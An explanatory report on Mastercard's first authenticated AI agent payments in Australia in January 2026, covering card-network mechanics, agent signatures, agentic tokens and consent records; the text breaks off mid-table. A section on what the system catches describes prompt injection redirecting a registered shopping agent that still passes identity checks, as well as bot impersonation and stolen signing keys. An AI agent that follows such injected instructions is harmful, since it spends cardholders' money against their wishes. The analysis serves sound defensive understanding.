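# Australia's first authenticated AI agent payments: Mastercard's January 2026 transactions

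## The two purchases of January 2026 and the card system that carried them

On 28 January Mastercard (2026), the American card network, announced that AI agents had made two purchases in Australia. One was cinema tickets from Event Cinemas, bought with a debit card from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA). The other was accommodation in Thredbo, a ski resort in New South Wales, booked with a Westpac credit card. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for its user, such as filling a shopping cart and paying. An agentic payment is one that an agent starts or completes for a person. Mastercard called these two "Australia's first authenticated agentic transactions". They ran on Agent Pay, the system for agents' payments that Mastercard had unveiled in April 2025.

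In a PayPal and YouGov survey that Mastercard cited, 48 per cent of Australians had already used AI assistants to help them shop online. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which regulates payments, reported in its *Review of Payments System Regulation* (2026) that agents already helped consumers find and compare products, but could complete a purchase and pay only in a small number of trials.

### Who took part

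CBA and Westpac were the issuers, the banks that gave the cardholders their cards and that approve or decline each payment. Either bank could therefore have refused the agent's payment.

Event Cinemas belongs to EVT, a listed entertainment and hotel group. The group also includes the Thredbo resort, according to EVT's *Investors* page. EVT's *Results presentation* (2026) reports about 11.4 million admissions at the group's Australian cinemas in the year to June 2026, and revenue of A$96.8 million at Thredbo. Mastercard did not name the seller of the Thredbo accommodation, but it was probably also EVT. In Mastercard's release, Andrew Turner, who runs technology at EVT, mentioned both "a night at the movies" and "a trip to the snow". When Mastercard repeated the exercise in New Zealand three weeks later, Westpac NZ (2026) reported that the tickets again came from Event Cinemas and the room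 from QT Hotels & Resorts in Queenstown, another EVT brand. If EVT did sell the Thredbo stay, both Australian purchases tested the same cooperative seller, so the test was narrower than the pairing of a cinema and a ski resort suggests.

IPSI, an Australian payment company, processed both payments. The business directory Clutch lists payment processing, data storage and tokenisation (replacing stored card numbers with safer substitutes) among IPSI's services, and its partner Azupay credits it with some of Australia's largest tokenisation projects. In the release, IPSI's head of product, Jarrett Baker, described the company as a leader in "orchestrated" payments. CommBank's *What's payment orchestration?* explains that orchestration gives a shop one connection to several payment providers and automatically routes each transaction among them. So IPSI most likely sat between EVT's checkout and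 the banks. Mastercard did not name the acquirer, the bank or payment company that accepts card payments on the shop's behalf.

The language model was Matilda, from the Melbourne company Maincode. Mastercard described it as a "sovereign large language model", roughly one that a country can build and run without depending on foreign firms. Maincode had used the word "sovereign" when it announced Matilda in August 2025 but had since dropped it. Its chief executive, Dave Lemphers, first demonstrated the model in public that October. Information Age's *Maincode debuts Matilda AI after ditching sovereign label* (2025) quoted him calling the idea of sovereign AI "very divisive". He said that Australians had made Matilda and trained it in Australia, but that the training data was not all Australian and included Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. The New Zealand announcement left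 out "sovereign" and called Matilda Maincode's large language model.

It is less clear which version of Matilda made the purchases. Lemphers told Information Age that Maincode used Matilda as a base for building "hybrid models for customer scenarios", and the version shown in October was trained on Australian rules football statistics. A month later, *'Too defensive': Maincode shifts away from sovereign AI label* (Moore, 2025) reported Lemphers's view that chatbots summarise documents well but are poor at automating business processes, because they hallucinate (state false things fluently) and explain themselves poorly. Lemphers said customers who wanted such automation needed models of a different design. Completing a card payment looks much more like process automation than summarising, so Maincode may have built a special system for Mastercard with its own safeguards, but neither company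 has described one. In the release, Lukas Wesemann of Maincode said only that the company's "hardware, software and design" could improve payments.

Whichever version of Matilda was used, the public had no access to it in January, so ordinary CBA and Westpac customers could not have used it to buy a ticket. Maincode's *Be one of the first to use Matilda*, an invitation with a closing date of 9 May 2026, sought about 15 people to try its "very first release" and asked them to keep what they saw private. Maincode did not open a test version to everyone until July, according to *Melbourne start-up Maincode announces widespread access to Matilda AI coding agent* (Dougherty and Croft, 2026). The uses the company then listed included drafting, summarising and working with files, along with a tool for programmers, but not shopping.

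### How an online card payment works

Suppose a person buys the same cinema tickets on the same website. The payment goes through these steps:

1. The cardholder chooses a film and seats, goes to the checkout, and types in a card number or picks a card that the shop has stored. By pressing the payment button the cardholder gives permission for the payment.
2. The shop's payment gateway, the software that links a checkout to the banking system, encrypts the card details and, as Stripe's *Payment gateways in Australia* describes, passes them securely between the customer, the business and the bank.
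3. The acquirer receives the request on the shop's behalf and sends it to the card network.
4. The network, in this case Mastercard, works out which bank issued the card and forwards the request there.
5. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account holds enough money or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. For some online payments it also asks the cardholder to prove their identity, for instance with a code sent to a phone. Then it approves or declines.
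6. The answer returns along the same path within seconds, and the shop confirms the booking. The money itself moves later. Stripe gives one to three business days as the usual range in Australia.

Payment specialists call this a four-party network, after the cardholder, issuer, acquirer and shop that it connects. The Reserve Bank of Australia contrasts it with three-party networks such as American Express, which acts as issuer and acquirer itself. No party in a four-party network has all the information about a purchase, so each relies on the others. The shop knows which seats the customer chose but can't see what is in the customer's account. The issuer can see the account and normally learns the shop's name and the amount, but not which seats were chosen.

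Mastercard's claim depends on what "authorisation" and "authentication" mean. "Authorisation" can mean the cardholder's permission in step 1 or the issuer's approval in step 5, and a payment can have one without the other. For example, a thief who types in a stolen card number may well get the issuer's approval without the cardholder's permission. Mastercard seems to assert both when it says the ticket purchase was "fully authorised with cardholder consent". "Authentication" means checking that a party is who it claims to be. A bank may authenticate a cardholder and still decline the payment for lack of funds.

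A weakness of steps 1 to 4 is that a card number works almost anywhere, so a criminal who steals it from one shop's database can try it at another. Payment companies therefore increasingly replace the number with a token, a substitute that they can restrict to one device or one shop. A token that works only at Event Cinemas, for example, is of little use to a thief elsewhere. The network creates the token and keeps a record of the card it stands for. The phone or the shop stores the token instead of the card number and sends it through the gateway and acquirer when the customer pays. The network then looks up the real card and sends the request to the issuer.

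Australians often pay with tokens, mostly without noticing. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay rely on them, and the Reserve Bank estimates that the three main wallets carried around 45 per cent of all card payments by the end of 2025. Subscriptions use them too, with the added advantage that a token from the card network can stay valid after the card expires or the bank replaces it, so the subscription continues. The drawbacks mainly affect shops. Some gateways and payment providers issue their own tokens that work only with that provider, so a shop that changes provider may have to ask its customers to enter their cards again. Partly for such reasons, many shops and payment companies still keep the original card numbers. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce momentum* presents "agentic tokens", which let an agent pay without holding the card number, as an extension of the tokens used in phones and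 online shops.

### What changes when software pays

Only step 1 has to change. The agent, instead of the person, chooses the seats, fills the cart and supplies the means of payment. The request can then travel through the gateway, acquirer, network and issuer like any other. This helps explain how Mastercard could stage the purchases with existing banks and an existing payment company, without a new payment system.

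The later steps, however, rely on what a person used to do in the first. Pressing the payment button is good evidence that a person wants this purchase at this price. With an agent, the person may have given permission earlier and in looser terms, such as two tickets on Saturday night for under $50, and the software then chose the film, session and row. The shop is dealing with a program instead of the customer it expected. To the issuer, the payment may look like fraud, because criminals also use software to enter card details. An issuer that cannot tell a customer's agent from a criminal's program must either block useful payments or let bad ones through.

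Mastercard said that in the ticket purchase, the issuer, the acquirer and the shop could all "see and recognize that an agent conducted the transaction". This is the most specific technical claim in the announcement. If it holds generally, a bank could set different rules for agents or trace a disputed payment. Mastercard did not describe the signal that identified the agent or say what CBA did with it. CBA may have used it to decide whether to approve the payment, or may only have received it.

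Accounts also differ on how much the person still did. Capital Brief's *AI bots buy movie tickets and book Thredbo stays in Mastercard trial* says the bots "autonomously" bought the tickets and booked the stay. The Reserve Bank, writing in June about industry trials in general, described agents paying with a "human in the loop", meaning the consumer reviews and confirms the purchase before the agent pays. A short article on the Business Council of Australia's *Mastercard* page comes closest to describing the Australian demonstrations. It says the agent picked the best option for the customer's preferences and budget and then completed the transaction "within defined permissions and with real-time oversight". It also mentions explicit customer consent.

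These accounts do not establish whether the cardholder had to confirm each purchase before payment. Explicit consent could mean that the cardholder approved the final cart, or that they agreed beforehand to let the agent buy something suitable. Real-time oversight could mean that the cardholder was ready to intervene or that engineers were monitoring the transaction. The Business Council's text is also promotional, and the Reserve Bank did not name the trials it was referring to. A confirmation step seems more likely because CBA called the trials "controlled", but this is an inference. The difference matters in practice because a purchase with a confirmation step is close to an ordinary online payment in which software has filled in the forms, while without that step the cardholder also delegates the decision to buy.

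### How much "first" covers

Mastercard's headline announces Australia's first authenticated agentic transactions, but the text beneath it limits the claim to transactions "on its network". Mastercard is well placed to make that claim because it has the network's records. It was not claiming that no agent had ever paid for anything in Australia.

AI agents had very probably made purchases in Australia before Mastercard's transactions. A program that operates a web browser can use a card that a shop has stored, and the payment looks like any other to the bank. The day after Mastercard's announcement, Information Age's *AI shopping arrives in Australia, retailers revolt* reported that eBay would forbid "buy-for-me agents" and other automated flows that try to place orders without human review from 20 February. The ban suggests that some people were already using such agents. Mastercard's claim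 would not cover those payments because nobody had authenticated the agents, which also meant that nobody could count the payments.

Visa (2026), Mastercard's rival, welcomed Australian partners into a program called Agentic Ready on 30 April, three months after Mastercard's announcement. Visa said the program would "examine how trusted agent-initiated payments could be enabled", which suggests it had not yet completed such payments with those partners. This is consistent with a broader reading of "first", in which Mastercard was first in the whole Australian card industry, but does not prove it.

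In online card payments, "authenticated" has usually referred to the cardholder, but Mastercard applies it to the agent in its release, writing that Agent Pay "recognizes and authenticates agents". Mastercard does not describe in the release how the person behind the agent proved their identity. For a similar purchase in Hong Kong, an airport ride, Mastercard stated that it had verified the consumer with payment passkeys, which let cardholders confirm their identity on their own device. Something similar may have happened in Australia, but the phrase "fully authenticated" does not establish that the bank checked the person. The Business Council's article adds to the confusion by calling the event the first "fully authorised" agentic payment, which is a claim about permission rather than identity.

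Mastercard and the payments company PayOS had completed the first live payment with an agentic token before the Australian purchases, according to Digital Watch's *AI agents complete first secure transaction with Mastercard and PayOS*. Australia's place in the order of countries is unclear. Capital Brief called it the third country in which Mastercard had run such transactions, after the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Mastercard's release mentions launches in the United States and pilots in the UAE and Latin America. If any of the Latin American pilots had included a live payment by then, Australia would have been fourth at best. Capital Brief may have left those pilots out because none had included a live payment, or it may have overlooked them. Neither source explains the difference.

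The partners' statements suggest that the technology was still at an early stage. Monica Wegner, who runs everyday banking at CBA, said the bank was "participating in early, controlled trials". Westpac's Carolyn McCann said Agent Pay "will make those moments quicker and easier", and Turner thought AI "could one day simplify" a trip to the cinema. In New Zealand, the February announcement listed Australia among the countries with pilots, and Westpac NZ said it looked forward to bringing the technology to customers "in the future".

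Mastercard was bolder. Surin Fernando, a senior vice president for Australasia, told Capital Brief that other companies had put agentic commerce 12 to 18 months away, whereas Mastercard believed the frameworks and capabilities "are here now". Fernando said it was up to retailers and marketplaces to act. The two positions are partly compatible, since a network can be ready before the banks and shops that use it. In late 2025, though, Mastercard had said that all its American cardholders would be equipped for Agent Pay by mid-November and cardholders worldwide "shortly thereafter". Two months after that date, two of Australia's biggest banks were contributing one card each to a trial, evidently because equipping a card is much easier than giving its owner an agent and a shop to use it with.

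### What the companies have not published

Mastercard did not give the prices of the tickets or accommodation, or the dates of purchase. The payments may predate the 28 January announcement. The release does not name the cardholders or specify whether they were customers or staff, whether they confirmed the final cart, or how the agent reached the checkout. CBA, Westpac, EVT, IPSI and Maincode do not appear to have published their own releases about the trial, and none of these details had been published by December 2026.

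The cardholders in Australia were most likely people working for the companies involved. The New Zealand announcement states that the purchase there "saw Mastercard use a Westpac-issued debit card", and Mastercard published the same sentence on its own site. Taken literally, this means Mastercard made the purchase itself. The Australian text has the same structure but does not say who used the card, and the two events shared a cinema chain, a payment company and a language model. Using employees would be normal for a first test, but the trial would then have produced no evidence about how members of the public behave when an agent spends their money.

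There is no explanation of how Matilda reached the checkout in the Australian purchases, and this omission limits what an outsider can learn more than any other. An agent can buy a ticket in two ways. It can operate the shop's website as a person would, reading the page and clicking, which might also work at thousands of other shops, but it may misread a page or run into defences against bots. Or the shop can connect it directly to the booking system, which is more reliable but works only where somebody has built the connection. The Hong Kong purchase used the second method. Mastercard explained that the agent came from a company called CardInfoLink and connected to the taxi and limousine network of the seller, hoppa. EVT's close involvement makes a direct connection plausible in Australia too. If there was one, the purchases provide little evidence about whether Matilda could have bought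 a ticket from a cinema that had not prepared for it.

On one slide of its August 2026 annual results presentation, EVT called AI "our new front door" and referred to how customers "discover, book and compare". The presentation does not mention the Mastercard purchases or payment by agents.

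## How Mastercard identifies the AI agent

When a program visits the Event Cinemas website and identifies itself as a particular company's shopping assistant, authentication confirms that the request came from that company's assistant. A separate check on the cardholder is needed to confirm that the person who sent the assistant owns the card. A correctly identified agent can still be dishonest or make mistakes, such as booking the wrong session.

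The difference matters when a customer disputes a purchase. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers of online shops, has separate entries for "rogue agent fraud" and "agent error". If a malicious or compromised agent may have made the purchase, Mastercard advises the shop to check the agent's signature and certification status. Those records are of little help when a legitimate agent orders the wrong size, so for agent errors Mastercard recommends keeping a record of the cart's contents at each step.

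When Mastercard launched Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, it promised that agents would have to register and be verified before they could pay, and that everyone from consumers to issuers and shops would be able to recognise their transactions (Mastercard, 2025). On 14 October it published instructions for shops, the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), introduced the framework in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* with three questions that shops face: whether a program is a legitimate agent or a malicious bot, whether the consumer authorised the purchase, and whether the agent followed the consumer's instructions. Authenticating the agent answers only the first question, but the framework also includes data meant to help with the other two.

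### Registration

A company that operates an agent must first get certification from Mastercard. Mastercard's guide to this stage, *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, lists four requirements. The agent must confirm the consumer's identity and get explicit authorisation before buying. It must pay with tokens and never see or store the card number. It must record and pass on exactly what the consumer asked for, including quantities and limits, and it must follow privacy rules. Mastercard then adds the agent to a registry of trusted agents, which shops can check.

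Certification offers some assurance that an agent works properly, because the agent must record instructions exactly. But Mastercard assesses the agent in advance, and software built on a language model can handle a thousand ordinary orders and then misread an unusual one. The guide gives no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of wrongly recorded orders. According to Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, networks can also monitor agents' behaviour and enforce the requirements once the agents are trading.

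Registration also lets the operator sign the agent's messages. The operator creates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and enters the public key in Mastercard's directory. Only software that holds the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check that signature with the public key.

Such a key normally identifies a service rather than one user's copy of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for instance, signs its agent's requests with a key that OpenAI publishes. The signature identifies OpenAI to the shop, but not the person who asked for the tickets. Under Agent Pay, the agent can send a separate signed identity token for that person so that the shop can, for example, apply a loyalty discount.

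### The agentic token

The cardholder then proves their identity to the company that runs the agent and authorises the agent to buy. The company asks Mastercard for an agentic token, which the agent uses to pay. Mastercard can restrict the token to one shop, a single use, an amount or a period. A token for the cinema trip might allow up to $50 and expire on Saturday night.

Mastercard writes that even a compromised agent "yields no usable payment data". This is true of the card number, which the agent never had, but whoever controls the agent may still be able to spend with its token. The cardholder's protection therefore depends on how tightly Mastercard and the operator have limited the token's use.

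The issuer must also enable a range of cards before Mastercard's existing token service for online shops will create tokens for them, as Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants* explains. Agentic tokens probably follow the same rule, because Mastercard built them on its existing tokens. If so, CBA and Westpac must have enabled the cards used in January.

Agent Pay also forbids agents from using a card that the customer has already saved with a shop, even when the agent has logged in to the customer's account. The issuer could not tell a purchase made with a saved card from any other. Mastercard relies on agents to follow this rule and requires nothing of shops, so if an agent used a saved card anyway, the payment could still go through.

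### How the shop recognises the agent

Many shops try to keep bots out, so the agent has to identify itself long before it pays. Websites have traditionally recognised programs by their IP address, a computer's numerical address on the internet, or by the "user agent", a line of text that names the browser. Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that a program can fake both. Mastercard adds that agents run on cloud computers whose addresses change often, and that CAPTCHA puzzles stop legitimate agents along with malicious ones.

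Agent Pay uses a method called Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. It applies RFC 9421, a standard for signing web messages from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. The check usually takes place at the shop's content delivery network (CDN). This is a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose servers stand between the public and the shop's website, where they deliver pages quickly and filter out hostile traffic. A single request for a page goes like this:

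1. The agent prepares an ordinary web request, for example for a cinema's session times.
2. The agent's software composes a short text. It contains the shop's domain, the path of the page, the times at which the signature starts and expires, the identifier of the public key, the signing method, and a nonce, which is a value that the agent uses only once. It also contains a tag for the type of interaction. Mastercard's tag is "Agent-pay-auth".
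3. The software signs the text with the private key. It sends the signature and the accompanying details as headers, the lines of technical information that travel with every web request. Another header gives the address of the directory that holds the public key.
4. The CDN checks that the signature is current and that it has not seen the nonce before. It fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a copy it has kept.
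5. The CDN rebuilds the same text from the request it received and tests the signature against it. If anyone has changed the domain, the path or the expiry time, the test fails.
6. The CDN applies the shop's rules. Typically it lets a verified agent through, blocks a request with a faulty signature, and treats a request with no signature like any other automated traffic.

The nonce and the expiry time prevent replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine signed request and sends it again. Mastercard tells shops to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes and to remember nonces for the same period. Including the domain stops a request copied from one shop from working at another.

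Shops that use a CDN can mostly switch this check on in its settings, and Fourez stressed that they would not have to write new code. Shops that build the check themselves need to be careful with Mastercard's guide, because its examples contradict its rules. The signature in its sample request lasts an hour, but the limit is eight minutes. The sample code accepts the two tags that Lohe and Allen described in October 2025 but rejects "Agent-pay-auth", so a shop that copied it unchanged would fail to recognise Mastercard's agents.

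Web Bot Auth is also not yet a finished standard, though RFC 9421 is. Mastercard expected the main specification to reach the IETF's steering group for review by the end of April 2026. But the protocol document, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), became a working-group draft only on 1 September, as version 00. Details such as the headers could still change, and operators and CDNs would then have to update their software together.

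Anyone can adopt Web Bot Auth, publish a key and sign requests, so a valid signature does not by itself mean that Mastercard has approved the agent. ChatGPT's agent, for example, signs with a general tag and a key on OpenAI's site. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* lists it among "platform-identified" agents, one step below those that a card network has certified. A shop knows who operates such an agent, but it needs a key from Mastercard's directory to know that the agent has passed Mastercard's checks.

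### Paying through an ordinary card form

If a shop has a direct connection for agents, the agent sends the token with a cryptogram, a one-time code that shows the token's use is genuine. But most shops have only a web form, with fields for a card number, an expiry date and a security code, and no field for a cryptogram.

Mastercard uses the Dynamic Token Verification Code, which Fourez describes as an agentic token formatted for the usual card fields. According to Mastercard's more precise developer page on virtual card tokens, which is not specific to agents, Mastercard generates a unique, one-time code and returns it with the token. This code is named "dynamic card security code" in the technical request. The agent evidently enters the token in place of the card number and the one-time code in place of the three digits from the back of the card.

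The token has the same format as a card number, so the form accepts it and the payment proceeds like any other token payment. A thief who copied everything from the form would have a code that no longer worked.

Mastercard described this idea three years before it launched Agent Pay, in the patent application *Payment transaction process employing dynamic account expiry and dynamic token verification code* (Malhotra, Sabet and colleagues, 2022). The method's main weakness is that the field holds only a short code. If the code has the usual three digits, a guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, whereas a cryptogram is far too long to guess. The limits on the token therefore matter more with this method than with a direct connection.

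In Mastercard's example, the signature covers only the web request's domain and path, not what the agent types into the form, so a malicious script on the checkout page could change the card details after the agent enters them. To detect this, the agent sends a second signed item, the Payment Data object, which contains a hash of the card details. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any digit changes. The shop computes its own hash from the number, expiry date and security code it received, and Mastercard advises it to decline the payment if the two differ. The object carries the same nonce as the signed request, so an attacker cannot attach it to another request. The hash check is optional for shops and, unlike the signature check, requires work on their own systems.

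### How the bank learns that an agent paid

Mastercard claimed that the issuer, acquirer and shop could all see that an agent had made the January ticket purchase. The shop learns this from the signature on the web request. That signature is used only before the payment leaves the shop, so the issuer has to rely on the payment message. Mastercard knows that it created the token for a registered agent, so it can mark the transaction as coming from one. It calls this "transaction tagging" and says that the tag identifies the certified agent. The acquirer handles the same payment and can see the tag too.

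Fourez and Haymond (2025) wrote in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* that Mastercard ties every transaction to a specific Agent Pay interaction, so that the consumer can find out which agent acted and where it bought the goods. With that information, an issuer could, for example, set a lower spending limit for agents than for people.

The agent's signature and the agentic token are separate signals, so one can work without the other. A shop that does not check signatures may accept an agentic token without noticing, because the token looks like a card number, but the customer's bank still sees that an agent paid. If a shop recognises an agent that then pays with a saved card, the bank sees nothing unusual. All the parties can see the agent only if the shop checks the signature and the agent uses an agentic token.

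Recognising the agent also affects how the shop checks the cardholder. An agent typically cannot complete 3-D Secure, which issuers use to check the cardholder's identity in some online payments. Mastercard therefore advises shops to skip it for a certified agent, or to expect it to fail and not treat the failure as a sign of fraud. The agent's operator should already have verified the cardholder, for example with a passkey.

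A shop that followed this advice and wrongly accepted a program as certified might also drop the check that would have revealed a stolen card. A newer version of 3-D Secure could reduce this risk by sending the request to the cardholder's banking app while the agent waits, but in 2026 Mastercard was still telling shops to watch for issuers that supported it.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol works in much the same way. Digital Commerce 360's *Visa, Mastercard both launch agentic AI payments tools* (2025) reports that Visa announced it on the same day in October 2025 as Mastercard's framework. Visa developed the protocol with Cloudflare (2025). Visa's agents also sign their requests under RFC 9421, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes further signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment. Visa uses separate tags for browsing and paying, while Mastercard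 now uses one for both. More important in practice, each network runs its own certification and directory, so an agent approved by Mastercard still needs Visa's approval before it can pay as a trusted agent with a Visa card.

### What the system catches

The simplest way for an agent to bypass Agent Pay is to type an ordinary card number into a checkout. For example, a person might give their card number to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer. The agent has no signature from a card network and no agentic token, so the shop sees unidentified software, or perhaps mistakes it for a person, and the issuer sees an ordinary online payment. If the card is valid and nothing looks suspicious, the payment goes through, and Agent Pay does not detect or record the agent's involvement.

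Mastercard accepts this outcome, but its tone has changed. In October 2025 Fourez wrote that shops could admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic". In its 2026 playbook, Mastercard compares blocking people's own agents indiscriminately to blocking mobile browsers in 2010, because the shop would lose real customers. It recommends letting such agents browse freely and adding checks at the checkout, such as a login, a code by text message, 3-D Secure or a purchase limit. It also admits that without credentials a shop cannot tell a customer's agent from a criminal's program built on the same software. Registration therefore gives shops a group of agents they can trust more, but little information about the rest.

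Tampering with a registered agent's instructions is a harder problem. If an attacker changes the card details on the checkout page, the hash no longer matches, and a shop that checks it can stop the payment. But an attacker may change the agent's goal, for instance by prompt injection, where text on a web page causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. The agent then signs its requests with the correct key and pays with a genuine token. It passes every identity check because it is the registered agent, and the tag may even reassure the issuer.

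Another Mastercard check may help in this case. The agent can register the consumer's instructions with Mastercard as an "intent", and the shop can compare them with the cart. Mastercard tells shops to reject a total above the registered amount and to review orders with different items or a different delivery address. If someone asked for two cinema tickets and the agent tries to buy ten, the comparison should reveal it. However, the agent itself registers the instructions. If the attacker reached the agent before then, the record and the cart may both be wrong and still match. A record signed by the consumer, as in Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, would be harder to falsify. The comparison is also optional on ordinary web checkouts, so many shops may not make it.

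Agent Pay performs best against a malicious bot that imitates a registered agent. A bot that copies only the agent's name fails because it has no signature. If it copies a signed request, the shop can reject the repeated nonce or the expired signature. If it signs with its own key, the shop won't find that key in Mastercard's directory. Even if the bot got past these checks, it would still need an agentic token and a fresh one-time code to pay as the agent.

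These defences depend on the shop making the checks correctly. The request contains the address of the key directory, and the sample code in Mastercard's guide fetches the key from that address. A bot could supply the address of a directory it had set up itself, so the shop has to decide beforehand which directories it trusts. In its advice on CDNs, Mastercard tells shops to add the card networks' directories to their trusted sources if the CDN has not already done so.

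A thief who stole an operator's private key could also sign as the real agent until the operator or Mastercard withdrew the key. Stealing a key would probably be difficult, but one key may serve all of a company's customers, so the theft could affect many people at once. A criminal with a stolen card number could more easily type it into the form without claiming to be anyone's agent. Agent Pay prevents criminals from impersonating agents but doesn't prevent this kind of card fraud, so shops and issuers still need their ordinary defences.

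Criminals can impersonate shops as well. An agent might pay a fake shop after missing a misspelt address or odd branding that a person might notice. Mastercard plans to let agents check a signed proof of the shop's identity against a directory of verified shops. Its 2026 guide described this system as optional and still in development. Until the system is widely used, a shop can have much stronger evidence about an agent than the agent has about the shop.

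### What the Australian purchases used

The public accounts do not show which of these components Mastercard used in Australia. Neither Mastercard, in its January release, nor the Business Council of Australia mentions agentic tokens, Web Bot Auth or the Dynamic Token Verification Code when describing the purchases.

An agentic token is the most likely of the three to have been used. Fourez and Haymond had called these tokens "core to Mastercard Agent Pay" four months earlier, and without one CBA would have had trouble seeing that an agent was paying. Web Bot Auth is less certain, because EVT was expecting one particular agent and could have recognised it by a password or a private connection. The Dynamic Token Verification Code would have been useful only if Matilda filled in a web form. Mastercard's developer guides do not establish which of the three were used, because they refer to events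 in April 2026 and so describe the system at least two months after the announcement.

It is also unclear which company, if any, had registered the agent. Maincode supplied the language model, but a model needs other software to visit a website, hold a signing key and submit a payment. Maincode, IPSI or Mastercard could have run that software.

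## What the cardholder agrees to, and how it is recorded

The bank and the shop need to know whose software is paying and what the cardholder has allowed it to buy. With a human in the loop, the cardholder confirms the finished cart before the agent pays. Otherwise, the cardholder sets limits in advance and the agent chooses what to buy within them.

A cardholder who confirms a cart agrees to a particular film, session and price, while one who sets limits agrees to a range of purchases, most of which they will never look at.

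### Where the line falls

The simplest way to tell whether a cardholder has delegated part of the decision is to check whether the shop, the items or the total is still undecided after their last action. If all three are fixed, the agent only has to carry out the purchase. Checking whether the cardholder was present when the payment went through is less reliable, because it misclassifies some familiar purchases.

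A streaming subscription is closer to a confirmed cart, at least until the service raises its price. The subscriber agrees once and is absent from every later payment, but the service charges an agreed price on an agreed date, so software has nothing to choose. An agent that bought cat food every month from whichever shop was cheapest would have to choose the shop each time.

A cardholder who uses a one-click reorder is present but may not look at a cart. If the button buys the same items as last time at a price displayed beside it, the click counts as confirmation, however hasty, because the agent has nothing left to decide. If the agent may substitute another brand when the usual one has sold out, the cardholder has delegated a small part of the choice.

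An agent that waits for a price to fall can buy without the cardholder confirming the cart. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a particular vacuum cleaner as soon as it costs less than $300. The agent decides only when to buy, which a simple program without a language model could do. But the payment may come weeks later, when the cardholder has forgotten the request or bought a vacuum cleaner elsewhere. The agent could send an alert and wait for the cardholder to confirm the cart with a tap, but the price may rise again before they do.

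Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a specification for recording what a cardholder has agreed to, makes much the same distinction. It puts reorders and one-click purchases in an "immediate" mode, where the user confirms the final details. It puts price-watching agents and automatic replenishment in an "autonomous" mode, where the user only sets limits.

The autonomous mode allows many degrees of delegation. The price-watcher leaves the date and the exact price open. A request for "something good at the cinema on Saturday" also leaves the film open, and "keep the pantry stocked for $200 a month" leaves open almost everything except the total.

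How carefully people check a purchase before confirming it also varies. Someone approving their tenth cart of the day may barely glance at it, and the record of the tap will look the same as if they had read every line. A faulty or compromised agent could even display one cart and submit another, which is why Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a "trusted surface" show the purchase to the user, as AP2's *Checkout Mandate* explains.

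### "Cardholder consent" in the Australian release

Mastercard wrote that the ticket purchase was "fully authorised with cardholder consent". This means at least that the cardholder agreed to the agent's use of the card, which is easy to arrange in a staged trial. The phrase could equally mean that the cardholder confirmed the cart or set limits in advance.

The sentence also looks like standard wording. Mastercard repeated it in the New Zealand announcement, changing only the spelling of "authorised", so it probably wasn't written to describe the details of either purchase. In both releases it refers to the cinema tickets. Mastercard made no such statement about the Thredbo booking, although the cardholder presumably consented to that too.

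According to Information Age, somebody asked the agent "to find and book" the Thredbo accommodation. If so, the agent probably chose the room, but a person could still have approved the choice before the agent paid.

According to the Business Council of Australia, an Agent Pay agent can start a payment only after the agent has been verified, "clear user intent" has been captured, and the customer has given explicit consent. Because the Council's article lists intent and consent separately, the cardholder may have made a request first and approved the result later, which would make both purchases confirmed-cart purchases. The same words could also describe a single screen on which the customer typed in some limits and accepted them.

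The better guess is still that the cardholder confirmed a cart. Mastercard would have to disclose whether the cardholder consented before or after the agent chose, and what the cardholder's screen showed at that moment, to settle the question.

### Passkeys

The bank may later need evidence that it was the cardholder who agreed. Passwords and texted codes are poor evidence, because criminals can trick people into revealing them. Passkeys avoid this problem because the cardholder types nothing that a fake website could capture. A passkey is a pair of keys like the ones agents use to sign web requests, except that the private key belongs to a person. That person's phone or computer protects the private key and uses it only after a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check.

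Mastercard's *Payment Passkeys*, a guide for issuers, describes how a cardholder gets one:

1. The issuer confirms the cardholder's identity.
2. The cardholder accepts Mastercard's terms of use and privacy notice and creates the passkey. This can happen at a shop's checkout, while saving a card in a shop's app, or through the bank.
3. The passkey is tied to that device and to details of the account, such as the card number, email address or phone number.
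4. From then on the cardholder can approve payments at participating shops with the device's fingerprint or face check.

The passkey is useful as evidence because the bank identified the cardholder before linking the card, so a later approval from that phone points to a particular customer. A fingerprint check on its own shows only that someone the phone recognises touched it. The evidence is still imperfect, because a partner or child who can also unlock the phone may be able to approve a payment.

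A passkey signature is evidence of consent to a purchase only if it covers the details of that purchase. If the phone signs only a request to confirm that its owner is present, the bank cannot tell whether the owner saw two tickets for $48 or a request to spend up to $500.

The word "consent" is ambiguous here. In the passkey guide, Mastercard uses it to mean the cardholder's acceptance of the terms in step 2, which happens once and involves no purchase. A company could truthfully report "cardholder consent" in that sense for a payment the cardholder never reviewed.

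Payment passkeys, which Mastercard used for the Hong Kong airport ride, are not available in every region, and Mastercard tells issuers to check before they start.

### The three layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard published Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026, five weeks after it announced the Australian purchases. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as joint work with Google and a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Mastercard may have tried an earlier version in January, but it has not said so.

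The record consists of up to three layers, each with its own digital signature. Layers 2 and 3 contain mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has permitted or of what the agent is buying under that permission. Mastercard sets them out as follows:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential provider to user | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, the card network, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
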